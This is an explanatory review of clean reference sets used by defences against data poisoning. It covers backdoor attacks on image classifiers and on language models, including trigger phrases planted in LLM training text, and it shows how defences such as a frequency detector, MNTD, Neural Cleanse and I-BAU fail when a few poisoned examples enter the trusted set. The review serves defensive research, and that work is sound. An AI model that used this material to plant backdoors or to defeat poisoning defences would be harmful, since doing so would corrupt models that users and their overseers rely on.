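# Clean reference data for poisoning defences: how pure it must be and how well it can be selected

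## What a clean base set is and why defences use one

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. In many defences, the defender takes a small set of examples, assumes they are clean, and checks the rest of the data, or the trained model, against them. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) call this the base set in *META-SIFT*.

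Some poisoning just makes a model perform badly. Ordinary accuracy checks usually expose this damage, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger.

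In the standard image example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs with a hidden fault. Its training data included pictures of stop signs that had a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, and were labelled "speed limit". The classifier then identified stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. Its accuracy on clean pictures dropped by less than 1%, so a customer testing it on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong.

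Language models can pick up backdoors from text in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that contained a few documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. The models wrote normally until the phrase appeared in a prompt, and then produced gibberish. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough to cause this, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

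### Three kinds of tampering

Each example in a classifier's training data has an input, whose properties researchers call features, and a label. An attacker can change either part, and Zeng and colleagues sort attacks by which part changes.

Label-only attacks change the labels and leave the inputs alone. The simplest is label flipping. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter that performs much worse after someone marks a small share of the spam as legitimate mail. An attacker needs little access. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists as possible attackers an intruder in the annotation software, an employee of a data provider who can edit only the label fields, and a handful of dishonest crowd workers. Zeng and colleagues describe label-only attacks as a way to lower accuracy, but these attacks can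 also plant backdoors, and *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) deals with auditing labels against that threat.

Feature-only attacks, also known as clean-label attacks, alter the input and keep the label correct. Some attackers do this because they can't control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools assign the label. Others do it to avoid detection. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) starts from the observation that wrong labels revealed earlier backdoor attacks. A person checking a slightly altered photograph of a dog labelled "dog" would find little wrong with it.

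Label-feature attacks change both the input and its label, as with the stickered stop signs. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a text version, in which the attacker inserts a trigger phrase into 3% of the examples and switches their labels to a class of their choice. The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues fit this classification only loosely, because the text a language model first trains on has no separate labels. They are closest to label-feature attacks, since the attacker controls both the trigger and what the model learns to write after it.

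### Four jobs for a base set

Clean data vary a great deal. A dog photographed from an odd angle is unusual, and so, perhaps, is a poisoned picture of a dog, and a defender with no reference has trouble telling one kind of unusual from the other. Zeng and colleagues distinguish four jobs that a base set does:

- To detect poisoned examples, the defender uses the base set as a sample of what clean data look like and flags whatever departs from it.
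- To detect a poisoned model, the defender uses clean examples as test material, for instance by searching for a small pattern that pushes the model towards one class when pasted on to them.
- To remove a backdoor, the defender retrains the model on clean examples, some of them with a suspected trigger added and the correct label kept, until the trigger loses its effect.
- To train robustly on noisy labels, the defender gives each training example more or less weight according to whether learning from it improves results on the base set.

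A recent detector shows the first of these at work. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, train a classifier on the suspect data and use it to turn every image into a list of numbers, $h$. For each suspect image they then find the weighted average of clean images from the same class that comes closest to it, and subtract:

$$r = h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

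Here the $h_j$ are the clean images, the $\alpha_j$ are their weights, and the remainder $r$ is the part the clean images cannot account for. A large remainder is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, since thirty clean images of dogs will not cover every way a dog can look. The method therefore looks for a class in which many images have remainders pointing in the same direction, as they would if they all carried one trigger. The clean images also supply the cut-off, because their own remainders show how far a harmless image tends to lie in that direction. With 30 clean images per class, the detector caught more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones on each of three datasets. A poisoned image among the thirty could spoil both the subtraction and the cut-off. The weighted average might then reproduce the trigger's mark, and subtracting it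 would remove the evidence.

Base sets usually contain 100 to 1,000 examples. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, count two well-known methods that assume 100 and three that assume 1,000. Zeng and colleagues say that this is often less than 1% of the data, which is true for large datasets but not always for the benchmarks researchers use. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 100 images are 0.2% of the data and 1,000 are 2%. Some defences assume more. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives around 5% as typical for methods that rely on clean data, and Han and colleagues cite one detector, De-Pois, that assumes 20% by default.

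The size of the set also depends on the number of classes. Thirty images per class come to 300 on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. A set can be large enough to remove a backdoor but too small to keep the model accurate. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), a reference set of 1% of a traffic-sign dataset removed the backdoor, but the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 94.23% to 70.17%.

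### Why the base set may come from the suspect data

A defender who can photograph some street signs and label them in-house has a base set, but many defenders can't collect their own data this way. Zeng and colleagues point to CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study of gibberish backdoors, observes that anyone can put text online that may end up in a model's training data. Buying the data from a single vendor does not help much, because any batch the customer sets aside as a reference has been handled by the same people as the rest.

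In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list limited access to trusted clean data among the practical constraints on defenders. Yang and colleagues (November 2026) still adopt a small clean reference set as a common setting in the field.

A defender could in principle collect a fresh set from another source. Its classes and the general look of its pictures would have to match the original, and someone would have to verify it. Han and colleagues note that the work of verifying a set grows in proportion to its size. Their own method needs only 22 verified images by default, 20 clean and 2 poisoned, and takes them from the poisoned training set. This assumes a forensic expert who can tell clean images from poisoned ones.

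The remaining option is to select a clean base set from the possibly poisoned dataset itself, which Zeng and colleagues call the data sifting problem. The defender normally does not know which attack to expect, so a selection method that works against flipped labels but fails against altered pictures is of limited use. A base set selected by a more general method can be used by any defence that needs one. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense*, for example, passes the data it classifies as clean to four existing removal methods.

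### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a filter or a human inspector goes through 1,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned, and sorts them as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged as poisoned | Passed as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of poisoned examples that go undetected, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share caught, here 60%, and recall and the FNR always add up to 100%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples wrongly flagged, here 90 out of 900, or 10%.

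Sifting precision is the share of the examples selected as clean that are actually clean. Here it is 810 out of 850, or 95.3%. The other 4.7% is the contamination rate. Unlike the FNR and the FPR, sifting precision depends on how much of the original data was poisoned. If only 10 of the 1,000 examples had been poisoned and the filter had made errors at the same rates, it would have passed 4 poisoned examples and 891 clean ones, and its sifting precision would have been 99.6%.

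Papers on poison detection also report a different "precision", the share of *removed* items that were poison, which in this table is 60 out of 150, or 40%. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it flags a single example, correctly, its precision is 100%, but 99 poisoned examples remain among the 999 it keeps, so its sifting precision is 90.1%, about what picking at random would give. If it instead keeps 100 clean examples and removes the other 900, its sifting precision is 100% but its precision is only 11%.

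The removal counts that Han and colleagues published show the gap in real experiments. In one experiment, a feature-only attack poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the data were already 99% clean. Their method, SAGE, removed 897 images on average, of which 480 were poisoned. Only slightly more than half of the removed images were poisoned, yet the remaining images were 99.96% clean. EPIC, a defence that uses no verified examples, removed about 20,000 images, of which some 60 were poisoned. This left the data 98.5% clean, slightly dirtier than before. Yet both methods cut the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack produces the output the attacker wants, from 95% to 5%. A low attack success rate is therefore no evidence that the remaining data would make a good base set.

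### Cheap and expensive errors

A defender picking a base set can discard most of the clean data, whereas someone cleaning a dataset in order to train on it wants to keep nearly all of it. To get 1,000 clean images out of the poisoned CIFAR-10 just described, a defender could discard 48,500 of the 49,500 clean ones, a false positive rate of 98%, and still have what most of these defences require. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) takes a similar approach when it selects data for training a model. Its benign subset can be far smaller than the full set of clean data because it only has to carry enough of the information in that data.

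Zeng and colleagues found that several defences break down even when less than 1% of the base set is poisoned, and that human inspectors and automated tools both miss some poisoned examples. A defender can therefore discard clean data freely and use a small base set, but that set must contain very little poison.

The defender can choose the clean images freely only if every class stays represented. SAGE wrongly removed roughly 180 to 220 clean images from the training set when Han and colleagues took their verified clean images evenly from all ten classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew them at random. Zeng and colleagues accordingly fill a CIFAR-10 base set with 100 images from each class. This is awkward for the defender because many attacks concentrate their poison in a single class, which a balanced base set has to include. In the backdoor attacks that Han and colleagues tested, 1%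 of the whole dataset was poisoned but 10% of the target class was, and a balanced base set has to take a tenth of its images from that class.

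## What probability and learning theory say about impure trusted data

The cheapest way to get a base set out of a suspect dataset is to draw examples at random and hope for the best. If a share $p$ of the dataset is poisoned, each draw is clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws are all clean with probability

$$P(\text{no poison}) = (1-p)^n$$

If 5% of the data is poisoned, a random set of 100 examples contains five poisoned examples on average and is completely clean about 0.6% of the time. Even at a poison ratio of 0.1%, a set of 1,000 is clean only about 37% of the time. To be 99% sure that a set of 1,000 is clean, a defender needs a poison ratio $p$ that satisfies $(1-p)^{1000} \geq 0.99$, or at most about 1 in 100,000. For a set of 100, the limit is about 1 in 10,000.

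Sampling equally from each class barely changes these odds. At the poison ratios in Han and colleagues' backdoor attacks (1% overall, 10% in the target class), 100 images drawn at random from the whole dataset have a 37% chance of all being clean, compared with 35% for a class-balanced sample of the same size.

When poison is very rare, a small random sample is likely to be clean. The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If they made up the same share of its documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents would have a 99.8% chance of containing none of them.

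### What a filter leaves behind

Most defenders will filter the data before choosing a base set. Out of $N$ examples, $pN$ are poisoned, and the filter passes a share FNR of those. The other $(1-p)N$ are clean, and it passes a share $1-\text{FPR}$ of those. The contamination rate $q$ of whatever gets through is therefore

$$q = \frac{p \cdot \text{FNR}}{p \cdot \text{FNR} + (1-p)(1-\text{FPR})}$$

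Here is what the formula gives for several imaginary filters when 5% of the data is poisoned.

| FNR | FPR | Contamination rate left | Chance that 100 random survivors are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 10% | 2.3% | 10% |
| 40% | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 4% | 10% | 0.23% | 79% |
| 4% | 50% | 0.42% | 66% |
| 4% | 98% | 9.5% | under 0.01% |

The FNR multiplies the whole numerator, so a tenfold cut in missed poison cuts the contamination about tenfold. The FPR only changes how much clean data is kept, so removing every false positive in the second row lowers the contamination from 2.3% to 2.1%.

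The last row puts a limit on how freely a defender can throw clean data away. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\text{FNR}}{1-\text{FPR}}$$

so what counts is the ratio of the two pass rates. Discarding 98% of the clean data does no harm if the same strict threshold discards an even larger share of the poison. In the last row it doesn't: poison passes at 4% and clean data at 2%, and the filtered set is dirtier than the original.

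For near-certain purity, the filter's FNR must be very low. Suppose 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, and the defender keeps the 1,000 clean images that look safest, along with any poisoned ones that look equally safe. For a 99% chance that none of the 500 gets in, each poisoned image can have at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of passing the filter.

### How little a clean spot check proves

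A defender might instead check a random sample of $k$ examples by hand and trust the rest if all $k$ are clean. If the checker makes no mistakes, a poison ratio $p$ would produce that result with probability $(1-p)^k$. If we treat ratios that make this probability less than 5% as implausible, the largest plausible ratio is about $3/k$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

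After 1,000 clean checks, the defender can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.3% of the data is poisoned. If 0.3% were poisoned, another 1,000 unchecked examples would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean checks, six times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The 1,000 checked examples make a good base set themselves, but checking them gives little information about the purity of the rest.

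Real checkers miss some poison. If they miss a fraction FNR of it, the bound loosens to about $3/(k(1-\text{FNR}))$, so a 40% miss rate raises a 0.3% bound to 0.5%. If a checker can't detect an attack at all, no number of clean checks can limit how much of that poison the data might contain. Drug trials that report no side effects pose the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three for such cases, but tells reviewers to ask first how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects.

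Random checking also wastes an inspector's time. In *Certified Computation from Unreliable Datasets*, Gouleakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017) choose which records to check by their influence on the result. Their method finds a small critical set for someone to verify. If any of those records are invalid, it removes them and starts again. For many problems, the number of checks needed to get within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the truth grows only as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers functions that satisfy a continuity condition, which limits the effect of small changes in the data. Backdoors fit this condition poorly, since a few examples can completely change a model's behaviour whenever the trigger appears.

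### Why a filter needs assumptions about the attack

A filter must keep its false negative rate very low even against attacks the defender has never seen. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can guarantee this without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature.

Researchers pasted pictures of hats on to some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A model trained on the result tended to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared in the picture. Yet a photograph of a cat in a hat, labelled "cat", is plausible. Some backdoors arise without an attacker. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model more likely to predict "tennis ball". Deer antlers have much the same effect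 in CIFAR-10. There is no principled basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls, and a detector that ignores every natural-looking feature will miss the hats.

Existing defences get round this by assuming something, often without saying so. Khaddaj and colleagues identify several kinds of assumption, each with its own way of failing:

- Many defences assume that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's internal representation. An attacker who knows this can design poison that mixes with the clean data.
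- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which a hat need not have.
- Some assume that learning the poison doesn't help the model on clean data. Some clean-label attacks violate this.
- Certified defences assume that the features a model needs for good accuracy each occur in more examples than the attacker can alter. Many useful features are rare, so these defences can tolerate only a little poison before accuracy suffers.

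Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on examples with some feature when $k$ of its training examples had that feature. The strength of the feature is what one more such example adds:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

The argument for this assumption is that an effective backdoor has to be strong. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first. This may not reassure a defender much, since the planted trigger is the one the attacker intends to use.

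To test the idea, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each of eight attack settings on CIFAR-10, each model on a random half of the data. They then measured how well estimated strength ranked poisoned images above clean ones (100% is perfect, 50% is chance). Seven settings scored 97% or more. The eighth, with switched labels and 5% poison, scored 60.9%, because a random half of that dataset still held about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the models to learn the backdoor fully, so one more example added nothing. Training on random 30% subsets raised the score to 99.3%. A defender would have had trouble noticing the problem, because computing the score requires knowing which images are poisoned.

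With that correction, the detection method based on this idea worked in all eight settings. After it removed the most suspicious images, models trained on the rest correctly classified 83% to 85% of triggered test images, compared with as few as 11% without a defence.

A trusted reference might seem to settle the matter. If cats rarely wear hats in data known to be clean, and often wear them in the suspect data, the difference is evidence of tampering. But someone has to think of comparing hats, and there are endless other features to compare. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a strong version of this point. They give the detector the whole training set and perfect knowledge of the clean distribution, and ask it to say whether the data contain a backdoor. If there are infinitely many possible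 examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. With a finite number $|\mathcal{X}|$ of possible examples, the training set must contain at least roughly

$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}}$$

examples, where $\delta$ is the error rate the defender will accept and $\beta$ is how far the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which makes about $10^{7398}$ possible images. With $\beta$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, the required training set has a size about 3,700 digits long. The number of clean examples the defender holds appears nowhere in the bound, because the detector already knows everything they could teach it.

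This bound is a worst case over every conceivable dataset and attack, so it rules out only a universal detector. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in particular settings. The bound disappears if the two distributions can't overlap at all ($\beta = 0$).

Sifting makes this problem worse. A sifting method with the wrong assumption passes cats in hats as clean and adds them to the base set. The defence then relies on a base set that contains evidence that hats on cats are normal.

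### Why half is the limit

The assumption that poison is a minority of the data is so common that it is easy to overlook. Zeng and colleagues' sifting method splits a dataset so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other, and it relies on this assumption to decide which part is clean.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) explain in *Learning from Untrusted Data* why something like a trusted dataset is necessary. Suppose half the data are real, and the attacker makes the other half an exact copy shifted some distance away. No algorithm can then identify the real half from the data alone.

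The assumption also has to hold at the level at which the method operates, such as within each class. An attacker who alters 2,600 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of dogs has poisoned 5.2% of the training set but 52% of the dog images. A method that selects the most typical dog images would then select the attacker's.

Charikar and colleagues also study what a learner can do when only a share $\alpha$ of the data is real, with $\alpha$ possibly far below one half. The learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. They call this list-decodable learning. It works because fake data that resemble the real data can't move the answer far, while fake data that would move it far form a separate cluster with its own answer. For estimating an average, the list needs only about $1/\alpha$ entries, and a single entry is enough once 51% of the data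 are real.

A small verified set can then be used to pick the right answer from the list, which Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning. Choosing among $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified examples, so going from 4 candidates to 20 only about doubles the number needed. In some problems, one verified example is enough. A few good examples can therefore make it possible to learn from a dataset that is 90% corrupt.

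The reverse also holds. If a problem is solvable with $k$ verified examples, a learner with none can draw random groups of $k$ from the untrusted data and solve the problem once for each group. By the purity formula, a group is clean with probability $\alpha^k$, so about $(1/\alpha)^k$ groups should include a clean one. If 10% of the data is real and $k = 3$, the learner draws about 1,000 groups and produces a list of about 1,000 answers.

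These results assume that every verified point is "guaranteed to be drawn from" the true distribution, and the theorems don't cover a verified set with even one point that wasn't. When a single example is used to decide between candidates, a poisoned one can lead to the attacker's candidate being chosen. The guarantees are also loose. For linear classification, Charikar and colleagues' general bound guarantees little, since a model that ignores its input does about as well. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) adds that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the verified examples could only be used to choose among rough answers.

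The basic idea has also worked in experiments. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) describes an algorithm that compares data from many suppliers with a clean reference set. The algorithm learned successfully with more than half the data corrupted or useless. A relatively small reference set was enough, but how small it could be remained an open question.

### Estimating the reference from poisoned data

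A defender without verified examples has to estimate what clean data look like from the suspect data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) measures how much this weakens a defence. The defence it studies discards training points that lie too far from the centre of their class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. It measures distance both directly from the centre and along the line joining the two classes' centres. One version, the oracle, uses the true centres, which no real defender could know. The other computes the centres from the training data, including the poison.

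On MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens, the attacker added 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. None of the attacks raised the test error above 4% against the oracle, and Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an approximate upper limit of 7% for any attack. Against the defence that estimated its centres, the error rose from 1% to 40%. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, the same proportion of poison raised the error from 1% to 22% against that defence, compared with 4% against the oracle.

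The estimated version fails because the poison moves the centres, which tilts the line between them. The region the defence accepts tilts too, until it includes points far outside the clean data. With 5% poison or less, however, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both datasets were safe.

Knowing the true centres doesn't always help. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even against the oracle. Each review was a record of which of 89,527 words it contained, and most of those words were irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. An attacker could therefore build harmful reviews that stayed close enough to the true centre to pass the defence's distance check.

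These results concern linear classifiers and attacks that aim to lower accuracy. The certificates rely on convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack, so they don't cover neural networks with backdoors.

### Trusted sets with some poison in them

Between the oracle and the fully poisoned estimate lies the case that matters most for sifting, a trusted set that is nearly clean. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each example its own known probability of being corrupt. Verified examples have probability zero, so semi-verified learning is a special case. For estimating the average of data that lie within a distance $r$ of the origin, the best achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor,

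$$r^2 \min_{t}\left(\frac{1}{N(t)} + t^2\right)$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of examples with a corruption probability of at most $t$. The first term shrinks as the data grow. The second never does, because a share $t$ of poison can always shift the average by an amount proportional to $t$. The best strategy is to pick a threshold, use everything below it and ignore the rest.

Suppose a defender has 1,000 clean images and 49,000 others that are each poisoned with probability 5%. The clean images alone give an error of $0.001$ (in units of $r^2$), while the whole set gives about $0.0025$, so adding the others makes the result worse. If the others are poisoned with probability 1%, the whole set gives $0.00012$ and the defender should use it all. The same formula applies when the base set is impure. A thousand examples at 1% contamination give an error only 10% higher than a thousand clean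 ones, but at 10% contamination they are worth only about 90 clean examples.

This seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that several defences fail at contamination rates below 1%. The difference is probably that averaging dilutes the effect of each example, and those defences do more with the base set than average it. For instance, if a defence sets its cut-off at the most extreme example in the base set, a single bad example can shift that cut-off a long way.

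Work on outlier detection shows what happens to cut-offs. In conformal detection, a model gives every example a score for strangeness, and a reference set turns the score of a new example into a p-value:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference examples that score at least as high}}{1 + n}$$

The detector flags an example when $\hat{p}$ falls below the false-alarm rate the user wants. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied reference sets that contain outliers. These outliers usually score high, which inflates the p-values, so the detector flags too few examples. The table gives averages over six image datasets at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, with detections relative to those made using the uncleaned reference set.

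| Outliers in the reference set | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, reference left as it was | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Detections with all outliers removed | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.96 |
| Detections after checking the 50 highest scorers and removing true outliers | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| Detections after deleting the highest scorers unchecked | 1.66 | 2.79 | 4.16 |
| False alarms after deleting them unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

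At 5% contamination, the detector found about half the outliers it would have found with a clean reference. Bashari and colleagues describe this as conservative, since their priority is to limit false alarms. For a poisoning defender, missing outliers is the more serious error, because any of them may be poison. Deleting high-scoring points without checking them is therefore a poor method for Bashari and colleagues' purpose but a tolerable one for a defender with clean data to spare, although a looser cut-off would bring some of the same gain.

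Insisting on purity can also make the reference set too small to be useful. Bashari and colleagues found that a large, slightly contaminated set worked better than a tiny clean one. When they used the 50 checks on a random sample and kept only its true inliers, the detector found nothing at the 1% target, because with 50 reference examples the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%.

None of these results is safe to rely on against an attacker. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) proves a similar result for particle physics, but only for contamination that is non-adversarial and has high anomaly scores. If the contaminants score low or enter the scoring model's training data, the false-alarm rate can exceed its target.

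Some corrections allow for an adversary. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025) assumes that at most $b$ reference examples are bad and adds $b$ to the count in the p-value, which controls false alarms whatever the bad examples are. A defender worried about missed poison would have to subtract $b$ instead. Either way, someone must know $b$, perhaps from an audit. A bound on contamination in a whole population doesn't limit the number of bad examples in a particular reference set.

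*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) splits the reference data into separate groups, calibrates on each, and takes a majority vote. One poisoned example can affect only one group. With eleven groups, an attacker has to corrupt six, but each group's reference set is then small, so its p-values are coarse.

Random labelling mistakes do much less harm than poison. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that even a small validation set with noisy labels is reliable for choosing between models. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) finds that accuracy on noisy labels is also a good guide to when to stop training. If 20% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong at random, a model with 90% true accuracy scores about 72% and one with 80% scores about 64%, so the better model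 still ranks first.

Methods that reweight training examples may be more vulnerable to impure trusted data. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a method first gives more weight to examples that agree with its small clean subset and less to those that conflict with it. Once the model fits the subset well, the method can no longer distinguish good labels from bad. If the subset contained poison, the first stage would presumably give more weight to similar poison in the training data.

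The wrong labels an attacker plants all favour the same behaviour. Suppose a base set of 1,000 images includes 10 with a trigger and a switched label, and a defender uses it to compare a backdoored model with a repaired one. Both are 95% accurate on the clean images. The backdoored model gives all 10 poisoned images the attacker's label and scores 95.05%. The repaired model gives them their true labels, which count as errors, so it scores 94.05% and appears less accurate than the backdoored model.

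## Experiments that put poison into the base set

Zeng and colleagues measured how five defences performed with a clean base set, then again after mixing some poisoned examples into it. They tested four of the defences against BadNets poison, which consists of images with a pasted pattern and a switched label. The fifth, MW-Net, deals with wrong labels, and its training set had random labels on 20% of the examples.

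| Defence and measure | Base set | No defence, or guessing | Clean base set | Poison added | Contaminated base set | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (poisoned images caught) | 100 CIFAR-10 photographs | 50% | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% | All |
| MNTD (AUC) | 1,000 MNIST digits | 50% | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% | 74% |
| Neural Cleanse (ASR) | 1,000 GTSRB traffic signs | 97.4% | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% | 56% |
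| I-BAU (ASR) | 1,000 GTSRB traffic signs | 97.4% | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% | 82% |
| MW-Net (accuracy) | 100 CIFAR-10 photographs | 69.99% | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% | 44% |

The AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The last column compares the contaminated result with the other two. For example, MW-Net with a clean base set made the classifier 21 points more accurate than it was with no defence, and contamination removed 9 of those points.

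Some of the same researchers had earlier developed the frequency detector and I-BAU, so those two probably did not fail because of poor reimplementation.

### The frequency detector

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that colours in ordinary photographs mostly change gradually. A standard transform, also used in JPEG compression, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes of shade to fine alternation between neighbouring pixels. In ordinary photographs, the fine, high-frequency waves are weak. A pasted square adds strong high-frequency waves because its edges are sharp, and a faint second picture laid over the first adds them by disturbing the smooth relation between neighbouring pixels.

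The detector is a neural network that classifies images as clean or poisoned by the strength of these waves. It needs training examples of both kinds, but the defender has no known poisoned images. The method therefore makes imitations by adding random blocks, noise, shadows or a faint copy of another picture to clean images. Both the clean examples and the images altered to imitate poison come from the base set.

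A poisoned image in the base set ends up in the clean half with its trigger intact. Every other image the attacker poisoned carries the same trigger, so a network that fits this one example closely may classify them all as clean. This is probably why a single image cut the detection rate from 99.95% to 3.11%, far below the 50% that deleting images at random would achieve. It is still surprising that detection failed so completely, because the imitation poison presumably included an altered copy of the same image, with the trigger still visible in most cases, which should have taught the network to treat the trigger as a sign of poison.

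The size of the base set also matters here. Zeng and colleagues say the detector's original setting was 100 images, but Zeng, Park and colleagues trained the 2021 detector on the full clean training set, which for CIFAR-10 meant 50,000 images and 50,000 altered copies. The figure of 100 comes from a separate test, in which they adapted a detector trained on CIFAR-10 to traffic signs using 100 clean pictures of signs.

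That test also shows why a detection rate should be reported with a false positive rate. Before the adaptation, the detector caught 99.6% of BadNets images among the traffic signs, but its overall accuracy on a half-clean, half-poisoned test set was only 68%, so it must have flagged about 63% of the clean signs. After the adaptation, it caught 96% and flagged about 17% of the clean ones. For another attack, which blends a second picture into the image, adapting the detector with the same 100 clean pictures cut the detection rate from 96% to 46%. Zeng, Park and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between the two datasets. The detector may be fragile even without poison in the base set, since 100 clean images changed its results this much.

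### MNTD

MNTD, introduced in the 2019 paper *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, inspects whole models rather than images. The defender trains many models, some clean and some with a wide variety of backdoors, and then trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. The paper calls this training procedure "jumbo learning". The method also chooses a set of test inputs, and the second classifier classifies each model from its outputs on them.

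Zeng and colleagues tested a version in which the defender trains 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones, all from the base set of 1,000 digits. If ten of those digits are poisoned, they go into the training data of every "clean" model. If ten are enough to plant the attacker's backdoor, all 256 of the second classifier's "clean" examples contain it. The classifier can still learn to recognise other backdoors, but the attacker's own backdoor no longer distinguishes the two groups. This explanation is a plausible guess, because Zeng and colleagues did not check whether the 256 models had picked up the backdoor. It fits the AUC of 62.78%, which is not far above chance.

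### Neural Cleanse and I-BAU

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are methods for repairing a backdoored model. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. A backdoor makes the target class easier to reach, so the pattern for that class is unusually small, and it serves as a reconstruction of the trigger. The defender then retrains the model on the base set, with this pattern added to some of the correctly labelled images.

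I-BAU skips the search through classes. It alternates between finding a change to the base images that causes the model to make many errors and training the model to classify the images correctly despite that change.

In both cases the leaked poison does damage because the model trains on the base set. The attacker's target in this test was the "keep right" sign. A poisoned image in the base set shows a different sign with the real trigger and is labelled "keep right", so the training meant to remove the backdoor also reinforces it.

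I-BAU did worse with 8 poisoned images than Neural Cleanse did with 30. Zeng and colleagues explain that I-BAU adds its reconstructed trigger to fewer images in the base set, so it has fewer corrective examples to outweigh the poisoned ones. They did not vary the number of corrective examples to test this.

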